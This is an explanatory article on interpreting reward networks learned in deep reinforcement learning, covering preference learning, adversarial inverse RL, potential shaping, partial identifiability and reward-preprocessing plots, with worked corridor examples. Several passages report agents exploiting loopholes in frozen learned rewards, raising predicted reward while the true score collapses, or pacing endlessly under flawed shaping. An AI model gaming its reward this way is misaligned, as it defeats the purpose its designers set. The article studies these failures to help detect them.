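# Interpreting learned reward networks in deep reinforcement learning

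## How neural networks learn reward functions

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. For many games, a programmer can write the reward function by hand because the game already keeps score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that it is unclear how to write a suitable reward function in terms of a robot's sensors for tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and that a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. One alternative is to train a second neural network to supply the reward,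 using human demonstrations or judgements as training data. Interpreting a learned reward means working out what makes this second network's output go up or down.

### Transitions, policies and returns

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s', possibly with some randomness. One such step (s, a, s') is a transition, and the reward function R(s, a, s') gives each transition a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results when a policy runs, and its return is the sum of its rewards:

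G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Christiano and colleagues set it to 0.99 for Atari games, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. For simulated robots they used 0.995, which makes the figure about 61%. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

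In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of coloured blocks. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) represented each state as the four latest screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked so that the input shows which way the ball is moving. The actions are the joystick moves. The reward is 1 for a transition that scores a point and 0 otherwise.

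Reacher is a common robot example in which a simulated arm has to bring its tip to a target. The state includes joint angles and velocities, and the action sets the joint torques. In the version that Tien, He and colleagues used in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), the true reward depends only on the distance between tip and target and on a penalty for large actions. The reward at every step therefore gives some information about how well the arm is doing, whereas in Breakout the reward is zero for long stretches.

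### Regression, preferences and demonstrations

The simplest way to train a reward network is regression on known rewards. The experimenter runs a policy, records the true reward r of each transition (s, a, s'), and trains a network R̂ to minimize the difference between R̂(s, a, s') and r. This is useful for research but not in practice, because anyone who has the true reward function doesn't need to learn one. Michaud and colleagues trained their networks this way on runs of an expert policy, and reasoned that the result should be more faithful than anything learned from noisy and biased human data. If such a network still goes wrong, bad labels are not the cause. However, an expert makes few mistakes, so the network gets little data on bad play.

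In preference learning, a person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better, instead of giving numerical labels. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people made them far more consistently than they assigned absolute scores. Their clips lasted one to two seconds. The person could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and the team discarded the pairs marked "can't tell".

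To turn comparisons into a reward, they assumed that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B depends on the two clips' returns under the learned reward, G(A) and G(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(G(A)) / (exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B)))

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo system for rating chess players, converts the network's rewards into a predicted probability that a person prefers one clip to another. If the rewards add up to 3 over clip A and 2 over clip B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is e³ / (e³ + e²), or about 0.73. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice. If the person picks A, the loss is about 0.31. If the person picks B, it is about 1.31, and training shifts the network's rewards to narrow or reverse the gap.

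Versions of the formula differ in small ways. Christiano and colleagues did not discount rewards within a clip, and Tien and colleagues did not discount them over the whole trajectories they compared. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses discounted returns. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice is. This lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71.

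The formula depends only on the difference between returns, so returns of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, and adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing when the clips have equal length. Christiano and colleagues also treated the scale as arbitrary, and on Atari they rescaled the network's outputs to a standard deviation of 0.05. A raw output of 0.04 therefore means very little by itself. Each label covers a whole clip, which was 25 time steps on Atari, and doesn't show which steps deserved the credit. The network has to learn this from many clips, and it may assign credit in a way that no person would.

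A reward network can learn better from comparisons between clips than from exact reward values. Christiano and colleagues tried giving the network the true total reward of each clip and fitting it by regression. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because reward sizes varied so much that regression became difficult. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

The remaining source of data is demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains that this problem has no unique answer, because many policies fit the same demonstrations and many reward functions make the same policy optimal. For example, adding a potential shaping term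 to a reward function does not change the optimal policy. The paper's method, AIRL, trains a discriminator network to distinguish the expert's transitions from the agent's, while the agent trains to produce transitions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a transition came from the expert, so the reward increases with D.

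### Training the reward and the policy together

Christiano and colleagues did not finish the reward network first and train the agent afterwards. They ran three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from that behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
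3. Supervised learning refits the reward network to the comparisons gathered so far, and the policy receives its rewards from the updated network.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Collecting them took between half an hour and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. Another 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, were enough to train a one-legged simulated robot to do repeated backflips, a behaviour for which there was no existing reward function.

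Collecting comparisons throughout training matters because the policy keeps changing, and a better policy reaches situations that the early comparisons didn't cover. In experiments that collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward network captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally went on indefinitely.

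Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added expert demonstrations to preference learning. Their agent first imitated an expert's play. They then trained the policy and the reward network together, using up to 6,800 comparisons per game. In some runs they generated extra comparisons automatically by pairing the agent's early clips with the expert's and labelling the expert's as better. Most of the other labels came from a program that computed preferences from the game's own reward, which let the team compare the learned reward with the game's.

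They also took reward networks from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents from scratch on the frozen rewards. This did not help significantly in any game, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the new agents did much worse than agents trained while annotators were still giving feedback. The new agents had found loopholes in the frozen rewards, so the predicted reward went up while the game score collapsed. With ongoing feedback, an annotator sees such behaviour once it becomes common and can mark it down. This matters for interpretation because the network being inspected is normally a frozen one, and its outputs are least trustworthy on behaviour that no annotator ever saw.

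### Reward networks for robots in 2025 and 2026

Christiano and colleagues' reward network for robots had two layers of 64 units each. Current reward networks are often vision-language models, large networks pretrained on images and text, which estimate a robot's progress on a task from video. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods. Some researchers take scores from an existing model without further training. Others train a model on the order of frames in successful demonstrations or on rankings, fine-tune a vision-language model to report progress, or have a language model write the reward as program code.

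In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 4 billion parameters on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. They trained it jointly to predict the progress made by each frame, whether the task is complete, and which of two videos better carries out a written instruction. The progress label for expert videos is the fraction of the video that has elapsed, so this part is regression on a stand-in for the true reward. The comparisons also need no new human judgements, because the team paired successes with failures, matched videos with the wrong instructions, and played stretches of video backwards to imitate a robot undoing its own work. Unlike in the Bradley-Terry setup, a separate output of the network predicts the preference, so the comparisons do not train the summed rewards directly.

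*RoboReward* (2026) also offers fine-tuned vision-language models, while *TOPReward* (2026) skips reward training. Its reward is the probability that an existing model assigns to the answer "true" when asked whether the robot has completed the task. Researchers also still train networks on preferences alone. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies this approach to recordings of real robots, treating each successful run as preferred to a failed one. Hwang and colleagues added short written reasons to each comparison.

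### Why anyone inspects the network

An experimenter can compare a learned reward with the true one only in a test setting. In other settings, the reward is learned because no true reward is available. Checking the learned reward against more human labels provides limited evidence, because those labels usually cover the same sort of behaviour as the training data. Michaud and colleagues argued that people should be able to find out whether a learned reward misses what they want before training a policy on it, and certainly before using that policy. Watching the policy afterwards may not show whether the reward or the policy training was at fault. *RoboReward* reports that even minor reward mistakes can noticeably affect how much a robot's policy improves.

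Earlier interpretability researchers in reinforcement learning had mostly studied policies. Michaud and colleagues wrote that their 2020 study was, as far as they knew, the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions. The closest earlier work they knew of was *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), by Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos. (Jacob Russell is not the Stuart Russell who co-wrote the 2020 study.) Russell and Santos fitted decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions about the input, to a given reward function. They then used two standard measures, Gini importance and LIME, to rank features by their importance to the reward, both in a single state and across all states. They argued that if the two rankings agreed well, a reader could trust the features as an explanation of the reward.

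*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) places both studies among the post hoc approaches, which try to explain an existing reward function rather than design one that people can read from the start. However, Michaud and colleagues thought it better to look for safety problems in the network itself than in a simplified copy of the reward, which is what Russell and Santos explained, because the original may have faults that the copy lacks.

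## Reward functions that look different but ask for the same behaviour

Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies the same way or, in a weaker sense, if they have the same optimal policies. Equivalent rewards can give very different numbers for the same transition, so a person inspecting a learned reward sees only one of many versions that would train the same behaviour. The simplest case is positive rescaling. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every return by 10, so the better of two policies stays better in any environment. Potential shaping also preserves the ranking in any environment, although it changes the numbers far more. S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action. It preserves the ranking only while the environment's dynamics (the probabilities of reaching each next state) stay the same.

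### Shaping the reward in a corridor

A corridor has cells A, B and C, followed by a goal G where the episode ends. The agent can step either way from B and C, but only to B from A. Entering G gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to each reward, where the potential Φ is a function of the state. A natural choice is minus the distance to G, so Φ is −3 in A, −2 in B, −1 in C and 0 in G. The step from A to B then earns 0 + 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2. The table also shows a potential equal to the best return available from each cell (0.81 in A, 0.9 in B and 1 in C), and a cruder reward that adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards G.

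| Step | Original | Φ = minus distance | Φ = best return | Bonus for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| B to C | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |
| C to G | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.7 | −0.171 | 0 |
| C to B | 0 | −0.8 | −0.19 | 0 |

Walking straight from A to G earns 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 under the original reward. With the distance potential, it earns 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.81. The difference of 3 equals −Φ(A). A run that goes back to A once before continuing earns 0.66 under the original reward and 3.66 after shaping, so it also gains 3, and the direct walk still earns more by the same margin.

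Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping never changes the optimal policy, whatever the potential. To see why, add up the discounted shaping terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

When the discounted shaping terms are added along a trajectory, the γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the trajectory never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. If it ends in a terminal state, the term is zero because Φ is zero there. Either way, the return changes by −Φ(s₀), which the policy can't affect because it has no influence over the starting state. This holds for any transition dynamics because the argument doesn't depend on them.

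Without the rule about terminal states, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) would depend on when and where the episode ended, which the policy influences. If Φ(G) were −5 in the corridor, entering G would give a reward of −2.5. The direct walk would then earn 0.165 in total, while pacing between A and B forever would earn 3, so the agent would do best never to finish the episode.

The progress bonus has a similar fault, because it rewards steps forward but does not penalize steps back. Pacing between A and B forever earns about 5.26, against 3.52 for walking to G. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to extra rewards that do not come from a potential. They also showed that any kind of change other than adding potential-based rewards or positive rescaling may change the optimal policy, unless one assumes something about the environment.

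Equivalent rewards have the same best policy in theory, but Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that shaping can make training easier or harder, so a real algorithm may learn different policies from them.

### Moving reward between next states

Now suppose the floor in B is slippery. A step towards C succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the agent stays in B. The original reward is 0 in both cases. Changing it to −2 for reaching C and 8 for slipping leaves the expected reward at 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 8 = 0, so no policy's expected return changes. But a plot of the rewards in a single run would look bizarre, with a large reward for every slip.

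Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this S'-redistribution. It stops preserving behaviour when the dynamics change. If the floor gets worse and the step succeeds only half the time, the expected reward for trying it rises from 0 to 3. The agent then earns far more by moving back and forth between B and C than by entering G. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any action whose outcome probabilities differ between two environments, redistribution in one can produce any expected reward in the other. Changing the reward for an impossible transition is a special case of S'-redistribution. The corridor has no jump from A to G, so a reward network could assign −50 to that jump without affecting any policy.

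This freedom disappears if the reward function doesn't take the next state as an input. However, shaping can then fail when the dynamics change, because the learned reward for each action depends on where that action led during training. In the corridor, such a network would learn a reward of 1.1 for pressing "right" in B. If someone swaps the controls, pressing "right" still earns 1.1 but takes the agent away from the goal. Fu and colleagues made the same point using a three-state environment with swapped actions.

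### What demonstrations and preferences leave open

Skalse and colleagues treat each kind of training data as a function of the true reward. If several rewards would generate exactly the same data, a learning algorithm cannot distinguish them, however much data it has, and can at best find one of them. They call this partial identifiability.

Some demonstrations come from an expert who usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones, with a probability that depends on how much worse they are. In B, stepping right is worth 0.9 and stepping left is worth 0.729 under the original reward. Shaping with the distance potential adds −Φ(B) = 2 to both, giving 2.9 and 2.729. The gap is still 0.171, so the expert picks each action with the same probability as before. These demonstrations therefore can't determine whether the reward has been changed by shaping or S'-redistribution, or what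 the rewards are for transitions the agent can never reach. Demonstrations from an expert who never makes mistakes reveal even less, because any reward with the same best actions fits them.

These limits also apply beyond small gridworlds. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that shaping leaves its fitting objective unchanged, and adds a normalisation rule to select a single reward. Economists who infer people's preferences from their choices face the same difficulty, because their standard model is mathematically the same as a common form of inverse reinforcement learning, as Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*. In all these cases, part of what a plot of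 the reward shows comes from a convention rather than from the expert.

When a reward is learned from preferences, whether the data can rule out shaping depends on what people compare. If they compare whole runs that start in A, shaping adds 3 to both returns, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same 54% chance of preferring the direct walk to the one with a detour, with or without shaping. More generally, comparisons of whole runs cannot rule out any shaping whose potential is the same in every starting state.

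Shaping can change the predicted preference between two short clips, however, because it changes each clip's return by an amount that depends on where the clip starts and ends. When a clip of A to B is compared with a clip of B to A, the original reward predicts that people will choose the first 50% of the time, and the distance-shaped reward predicts 87%. Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons of clips determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. The proof requires unlimited comparisons, clips of every length (including empty ones), and human errors that follow the formula precisely. People who never made mistakes would reveal less about the reward, because the error rate shows how far apart two returns are.

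Real comparisons are limited in number, and Christiano and colleagues' Atari clips were all the same length. Collecting more comparisons could also push the network further towards the shaped reward, because a person who wants the agent to reach G will probably prefer the clip that moves towards it, and this judgement fits the shaped reward better than the original. In one experiment, Jenner and Gleave imitated such annotators by shaping the true reward before generating preferences from it, reasoning that people already reward partial progress.

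### How AIRL tries to separate out the shaping

AIRL, the adversarial method that learns from demonstrations, tries to deal with shaping during training. Its discriminator's output is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's current policy takes action a, and f is a learned function. If f can be any function of state and action, then perfect training makes it equal to the expert's advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual result from that state. In the corridor, this would look much like the column for the best-return potential: zero for every correct move, a small penalty for every wrong one, and no sign of a goal.

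Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned parts:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The h terms have the form of potential shaping, so h can absorb the shaping while g learns the reward. After training, the experimenter keeps g and discards h. In theory, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the best achievable return plus a constant. The constant in g doesn't affect behaviour in tasks that never end, but it could in the corridor, where adding 1 to every step would make avoiding G worthwhile.

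The proof assumes that training succeeds perfectly, that actions have predictable outcomes, and that the true reward depends only on the current state. A reward for entering G violates the last assumption, because a step from C earns 1 or 0 depending on its direction. The environment must also satisfy what Fu and colleagues call the decomposability condition. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and the condition requires a chain of these links between every pair of states.

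The corridor fails this test. B links A with C, and C links B with G, but no state links one pair to the other. The potential can therefore be 1 in A and C and 0 in B and G, which adds −1 to each step out of A or C and 0.9 to each step out of B. These amounts depend only on the current state, so g can contain them. In a new environment that allows standing still, the agent could stay in B and collect 0.9 at every step. If standing still had been possible during training, it would have linked A with B and ruled out this potential.

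*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports cases that satisfy the condition but in which AIRL still can't recover the reward up to a constant. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) replace the condition with a requirement that P − I have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the optimal policy and I is the identity matrix. They show that large random matrices almost always meet this requirement, and they get similar results when they add some information, such as the positions of obstacles. They conclude from this that poor transfer comes from unstable policy training rather than AIRL's design.

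That conclusion seems too strong. The transition matrix of a corridor or a robot arm is not much like a random matrix, because the agent can only move to nearby states. The rank test also doesn't rule out the alternating pattern. In a closed ring of four cells where the agent always steps left or right, P − I has rank 3, as required, yet adding −1 and 0.9 in alternate cells doesn't change the optimal policy.

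Fu and colleagues tested the split in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where AIRL with a state-only g recovered the true reward. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped reward, and under new dynamics the resulting policy was only slightly better than random. In a maze whose wall moved after training, only the policy trained on the state-only reward reached the goal consistently. They also trained a reward on a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to crawl and scored 130, compared with 315 for training on the true reward. None of the other learning methods moved it forward.

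Another approach is to collect demonstrations in more than one environment. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to remove the ambiguity. Their algorithm chooses the environment where the next demonstration would be most informative, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested. Their theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is much simpler than a deep network reading pixels.

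### Misreading the picture

A person looking at a reward network can therefore reject a correct objective because its numbers look strange, or accept a wrong one because its numbers look familiar. They might reject the best-return column, for example, because it gives zero reward for reaching the goal. On a plot of the direct walk to G, the distance-shaped reward is 1.2, 1.1, 2 and the progress bonus is 1, 1, 2. These look similar, but the distance-shaped reward trains an agent to reach the goal, while the progress bonus trains it to pace back and forth. The difference that causes the pacing appears only on backward steps, which a good demonstration doesn't contain.

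One of Michaud and colleagues' gridworld reward networks could have misled people in two ways. The true reward was 1 for reaching a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners, and the network's outputs closely matched it. But the network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. In a second gridworld with goals in both corners, it gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere, which looks like a failure. Policies trained on it still earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues noted that the network would fail badly if the environment contained an object that erased the goals, because the agent would head straight for that object.

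Shaping can distort saliency maps as well as plots, since the network's output includes the shaping term. If the true reward is available, researchers can compare the learned reward with it using the EPIC distance, which ignores potential shaping and positive rescaling. Otherwise, they can search for a simpler equivalent reward and plot that, as Jenner and Gleave did. Jenner and Gleave's results still looked noisy for gridworld rewards learned by AIRL and from preferences, which suggests that those networks had learned something other than a shaped version of the true reward.

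## Plotting a reward and simplifying it first

The most direct way to inspect a learned reward is to evaluate it on many transitions and plot the results. In a small gridworld, a single heatmap can cover every transition. Robot control tasks and video games have too many transitions for this, so researchers can instead plot the reward over time along a few rollouts. Potential shaping can make both kinds of plot unreadable, so Jenner and Gleave proposed removing as much of it as possible before plotting, which they call reward preprocessing.

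### Heatmaps of every transition

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) draws each cell of a gridworld as a square with a central circle and four triangular wedges around it. The circle's colour shows the reward for staying in the cell, and each wedge's colour shows the reward for leaving across that side. Jenner and Gleave use the same layout for 10 by 10 grids, each of which has 500 coloured shapes. In the corridor from the previous section, the right-hand wedge of B would show the reward for stepping from B to C, and the left-hand wedge of C would show the reward for stepping back. A heatmap of the progress bonus would therefore include the backward steps that reveal its fault, but the reader would still have to notice that their rewards are 0 when they should be negative.

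In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) drew a separate grid for each action instead. The rewards could range from −10 to 10, but they clipped the colours at −4 and 4 to increase the contrast, so a reward of 4 looks the same as a reward of 10. In another of their tasks, the agent moves along a line and has to pick up a key before going to the goal. They needed six bars to show that reward, one for each combination of the three actions and whether the agent had the key, and every further variable in the state multiplies the number of plots.

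A heatmap also leaves out the dynamics, which a reader needs to know to predict the agent's route. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a 3 by 3 gridworld, named Path and Cliff, which have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the optimal policy for Cliff takes it out of the middle row and along the top, where it accepts a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling into a cell with a penalty of 4.

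Some of the colours may also mean very little. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns in its discussion of the EPIC distance that a learned reward gives inaccurate values outside its training distribution. The same problem affects a heatmap that includes transitions missing from the training data. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns a probability distribution over rewards, deals with this by drawing smaller coloured squares in cells where the model is less certain. Its heatmaps show rewards learned from 2 demonstrations, 256 comparisons or 128 ratings. Each heatmap is rescaled separately, so the same colour in two of them may not mean the same reward.

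### Curves along rollouts

When there are too many states for a heatmap, the usual plot shows the reward at each step against time. It works for any environment and includes only transitions that happened, but it shows nothing about states the policy didn't visit or actions it didn't take.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that exploits this. In the task, a point mass must get round a wall in a maze to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. An expert wouldn't normally go near that spot, so the curves for Mirage and the true reward would be nearly identical along an expert's rollouts. Policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward. Rollouts that mixed expert and random actions did reach the spot, so plotting a more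 varied set of runs is an easy precaution.

### How preprocessing works

Jenner and Gleave's method has four steps:

1. Decide which rewards count as equivalent.
2. Choose a cost that is low when a reward is easy to read.
3. Search the equivalent rewards for the one with the lowest cost.
4. Plot that reward instead of the original.

For the first step, they allowed only potential shaping, because it preserves the ranking of policies under any dynamics. They left out positive rescaling because their plots can handle rewards of any size. Allowing it could also prevent the search from converging, since halving every reward halves the absolute-value cost below, and the search could keep shrinking the whole reward towards zero.

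The search uses a second neural network, Φ_θ, which gives each state a potential and has adjustable parameters θ. The simplified reward is

r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ_θ(s') − Φ_θ(s)

where r is the learned reward. In gridworlds a table with one potential per cell takes the place of the network. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, then adjusts θ to reduce the cost of r'.

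The first of the two costs favours sparse rewards, which are zero or nearly zero on most transitions, so that the reader only has to look at the exceptions:

J_sparse(r') = E[f(r'(s, a, s'))]

The other favours smooth rewards, which change little from one step to the next:

J_smooth(r') = E[f(r'(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − r'(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₂))]

E is an average over transitions or, in the smoothness cost, over pairs of consecutive transitions. In gridworlds, Jenner and Gleave weighted all possible transitions equally. In continuous environments, they drew transitions from the same distribution as the rollouts they plotted. The function f(x) is either |x| (the L1 version) or log(1 + |x|). The logarithmic version gives a lower cost to one large reward than to many small ones with the same sum. For example, f is 0.69 for a single reward of 1 and totals 0.95 over ten rewards of 0.1.

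Gradient descent can't minimise the number of non-zero rewards, a more literal measure of sparsity, because that number doesn't change smoothly with θ. Noise is also a problem, because a learned reward is rarely equivalent to one that is exactly zero anywhere.

On the corridor's direct walk, the L1 sparsity cost is 0.33 for the original reward and 1.43 for the distance-shaped one. The L1 smoothness cost is 0.5 for both, because the changes between steps are 0 and 1 for the original reward and 0.1 and 0.9 for the shaped one, and both pairs average 0.5. Jenner and Gleave don't expect any single cost to capture readability and suggest showing people the results of several.

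The method can treat the learned reward as a black box. Gradient descent uses the derivative of the cost with respect to θ, and θ appears only in the two Φ terms. The value of r enters the cost as a plain number, so there is no need to inspect or differentiate the reward network. The method would work just as well on a decision tree or a reward written as program code.

### What the method recovered

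Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on rewards they had shaped themselves. One gridworld reward, Goal, is 1 on a single square in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. They shaped it with three potentials: the distance to the goal in horizontal and vertical steps, the negative of that distance, and random numbers. For each potential, minimizing either cost produced a heatmap close to the original. Another reward, Path, encourages the agent to follow a diagonal route to the goal. Although Path is not sparse, its sparsity cost is lower than that of its shaped versions, so the search recovered its pattern too. Results were similar for the L1 and logarithmic versions of the costs.

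Learned rewards were harder to interpret. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models for the same two tasks, some on preferences computed from the true reward and some with AIRL on rollouts of an expert policy. Preprocessing tended to make the goal stand out a little more in the preference-trained rewards, but their heatmaps were still very noisy. The AIRL rewards differed more from the true reward, and shaping couldn't remove the difference.

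Jenner and Gleave's conclusion that the errors go beyond shaping is sound for the gridworlds. Shaping can adjust only 100 potentials to simplify 500 rewards, so it can't cancel independent errors in all of them. The problem is also convex with the L1 sparsity objective, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. But the heatmaps don't show whether the errors would matter to an agent. Gleave and colleagues' maze results suggest that errors matter more in AIRL rewards than in preference-learned ones. In the maze, a policy trained on a preference-learned reward had a true return of −5.57, close to the −5.19 for the true reward, while policies trained on two AIRL rewards had true returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

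The method worked better in mountain car, a standard control task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Jenner and Gleave plotted two preference-trained reward networks along expert rollouts, and preprocessing made both curves much simpler. The improvement was greater for the network trained on preferences from a shaped reward, and the sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost. Some noise remained in the curves, but when they shaped the true reward by hand and preprocessed it, the curves were simple and noise-free. They concluded that the remaining noise probably reflects errors in the learned rewards.

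That conclusion is less secure than the one about gridworlds. A flexible enough potential can cancel any sequence of rewards, including errors, along a rollout that never visits the same state twice. In the corridor, the best-return potential turns the rewards on the direct walk into 0, 0, 0, and the goal disappears from the plot. Jenner and Gleave used small networks, and for some rewards a linear function, which can't fit every bump in a curve. The remaining noise is therefore what a simple potential couldn't cancel, and a larger network might have removed more of it, along with some of the real reward.

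### The simplest version of the corridor reward

When the plot includes backward steps, minimising the L1 cost can also remove the reward for reaching the goal, which a reader would look for. The corridor has five possible transitions, and its potential at the goal has to be 0 because the episode ends there. Minimising the sum of the absolute rewards over these transitions gives the best-return column from the previous section. Its only non-zero rewards are the penalties for turning back, −0.171 for B to A and −0.19 for C to B. They total 0.361 in absolute value, against 1 for the original reward and 5.8 for the distance-shaped one.

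The logarithmic cost also prefers the best-return version to the original, by 0.33 to 0.69. A count of non-zero rewards would choose the original. Squaring the rewards before adding them gives yet another answer, with a small non-zero reward on every step:

| Version of the reward | Non-zero rewards | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance-shaped | 5 | 5.8 | 7.78 |
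| Best return | 2 | 0.361 | 0.065 |
| Smallest squares | 5 | 0.418 | 0.038 |

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) studies the squared version as a way to pick one standard representative from each set of equivalent rewards. It proves that exactly one reward in each set is divergence-free, meaning that at every state the outgoing rewards equal the discounted incoming ones, and that this reward also has the smallest sum of squares. In the corridor's smallest-squares version, for instance, the only step out of A earns −0.089 and the only step into A earns −0.099, which is −0.089 after discounting. Uniqueness is useful for measuring the distance between rewards, but it doesn't make the result readable. The corridor's five rewards in this version are −0.089, −0.080, 0.038, −0.099 and −0.110.

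The result also depends on the size of the environment. Each extra cell in the corridor adds another penalized backward step, which raises the objective for the best-return version, while the objective for the original stays at 1. With eight cells before the goal, the best-return version has the lower value, 0.99. With nine, its value would be 1.08, and the minimum would switch back to the original sparse reward. This may partly explain why Jenner and Gleave's 10 by 10 grids kept their goals.

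The rule about terminal states can't be relaxed. If the search could vary the goal's potential freely, it would set it to −1/0.9. Entering the goal would then earn 1 − 1 = 0, and with the other potentials at 0, the whole reward would vanish and the cost function would be 0. Tasks that never end allow a milder version of this, because adding a constant to every reward is then a form of shaping, as Gleave and colleagues point out. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a potential of 10 in every state subtracts 1 from every reward. Preprocessing can therefore move a whole curve up or down in such tasks, so the sign of a reward may be meaningless.

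### Designing a sparse reward from the start

Devidze and colleagues approached sparsity from the other direction with ExpRD, which starts with a known reward and a known optimal policy and designs a new reward that is easy to read and to learn from. These goals conflict. Shaping with the best achievable return makes learning trivial because the correct action is visible at every step, but it also gives nearly every state a non-zero reward. In the corridor, the L1 cost selects this reward, which shows that a small total can be a poor proxy for readability.

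ExpRD limits the number of states, besides the goal, that may have a reward. Within that limit, it maximises how clearly good actions beat bad ones over several time horizons, from 1 step to 32 in the experiments. It adds states one at a time, choosing whichever helps most. A constraint ensures that any policy optimal for the new reward is also optimal for the old one. This guarantee is weaker than potential shaping's, since some of the old optimal policies may no longer be optimal, but it allows more simplification.

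Devidze and colleagues tested ExpRD in a gridworld with four rooms and 49 cells. The agent learned a poor policy from a hand-made reward that gave +1 for correct actions and −1 for others in five chosen cells. ExpRD corrected this problem using the same five cells, and did about as well when it chose just three cells itself. In the task with the key, the agent couldn't learn from the original reward but learned quickly from a design with five rewarded states, which included a high reward for picking up the key.

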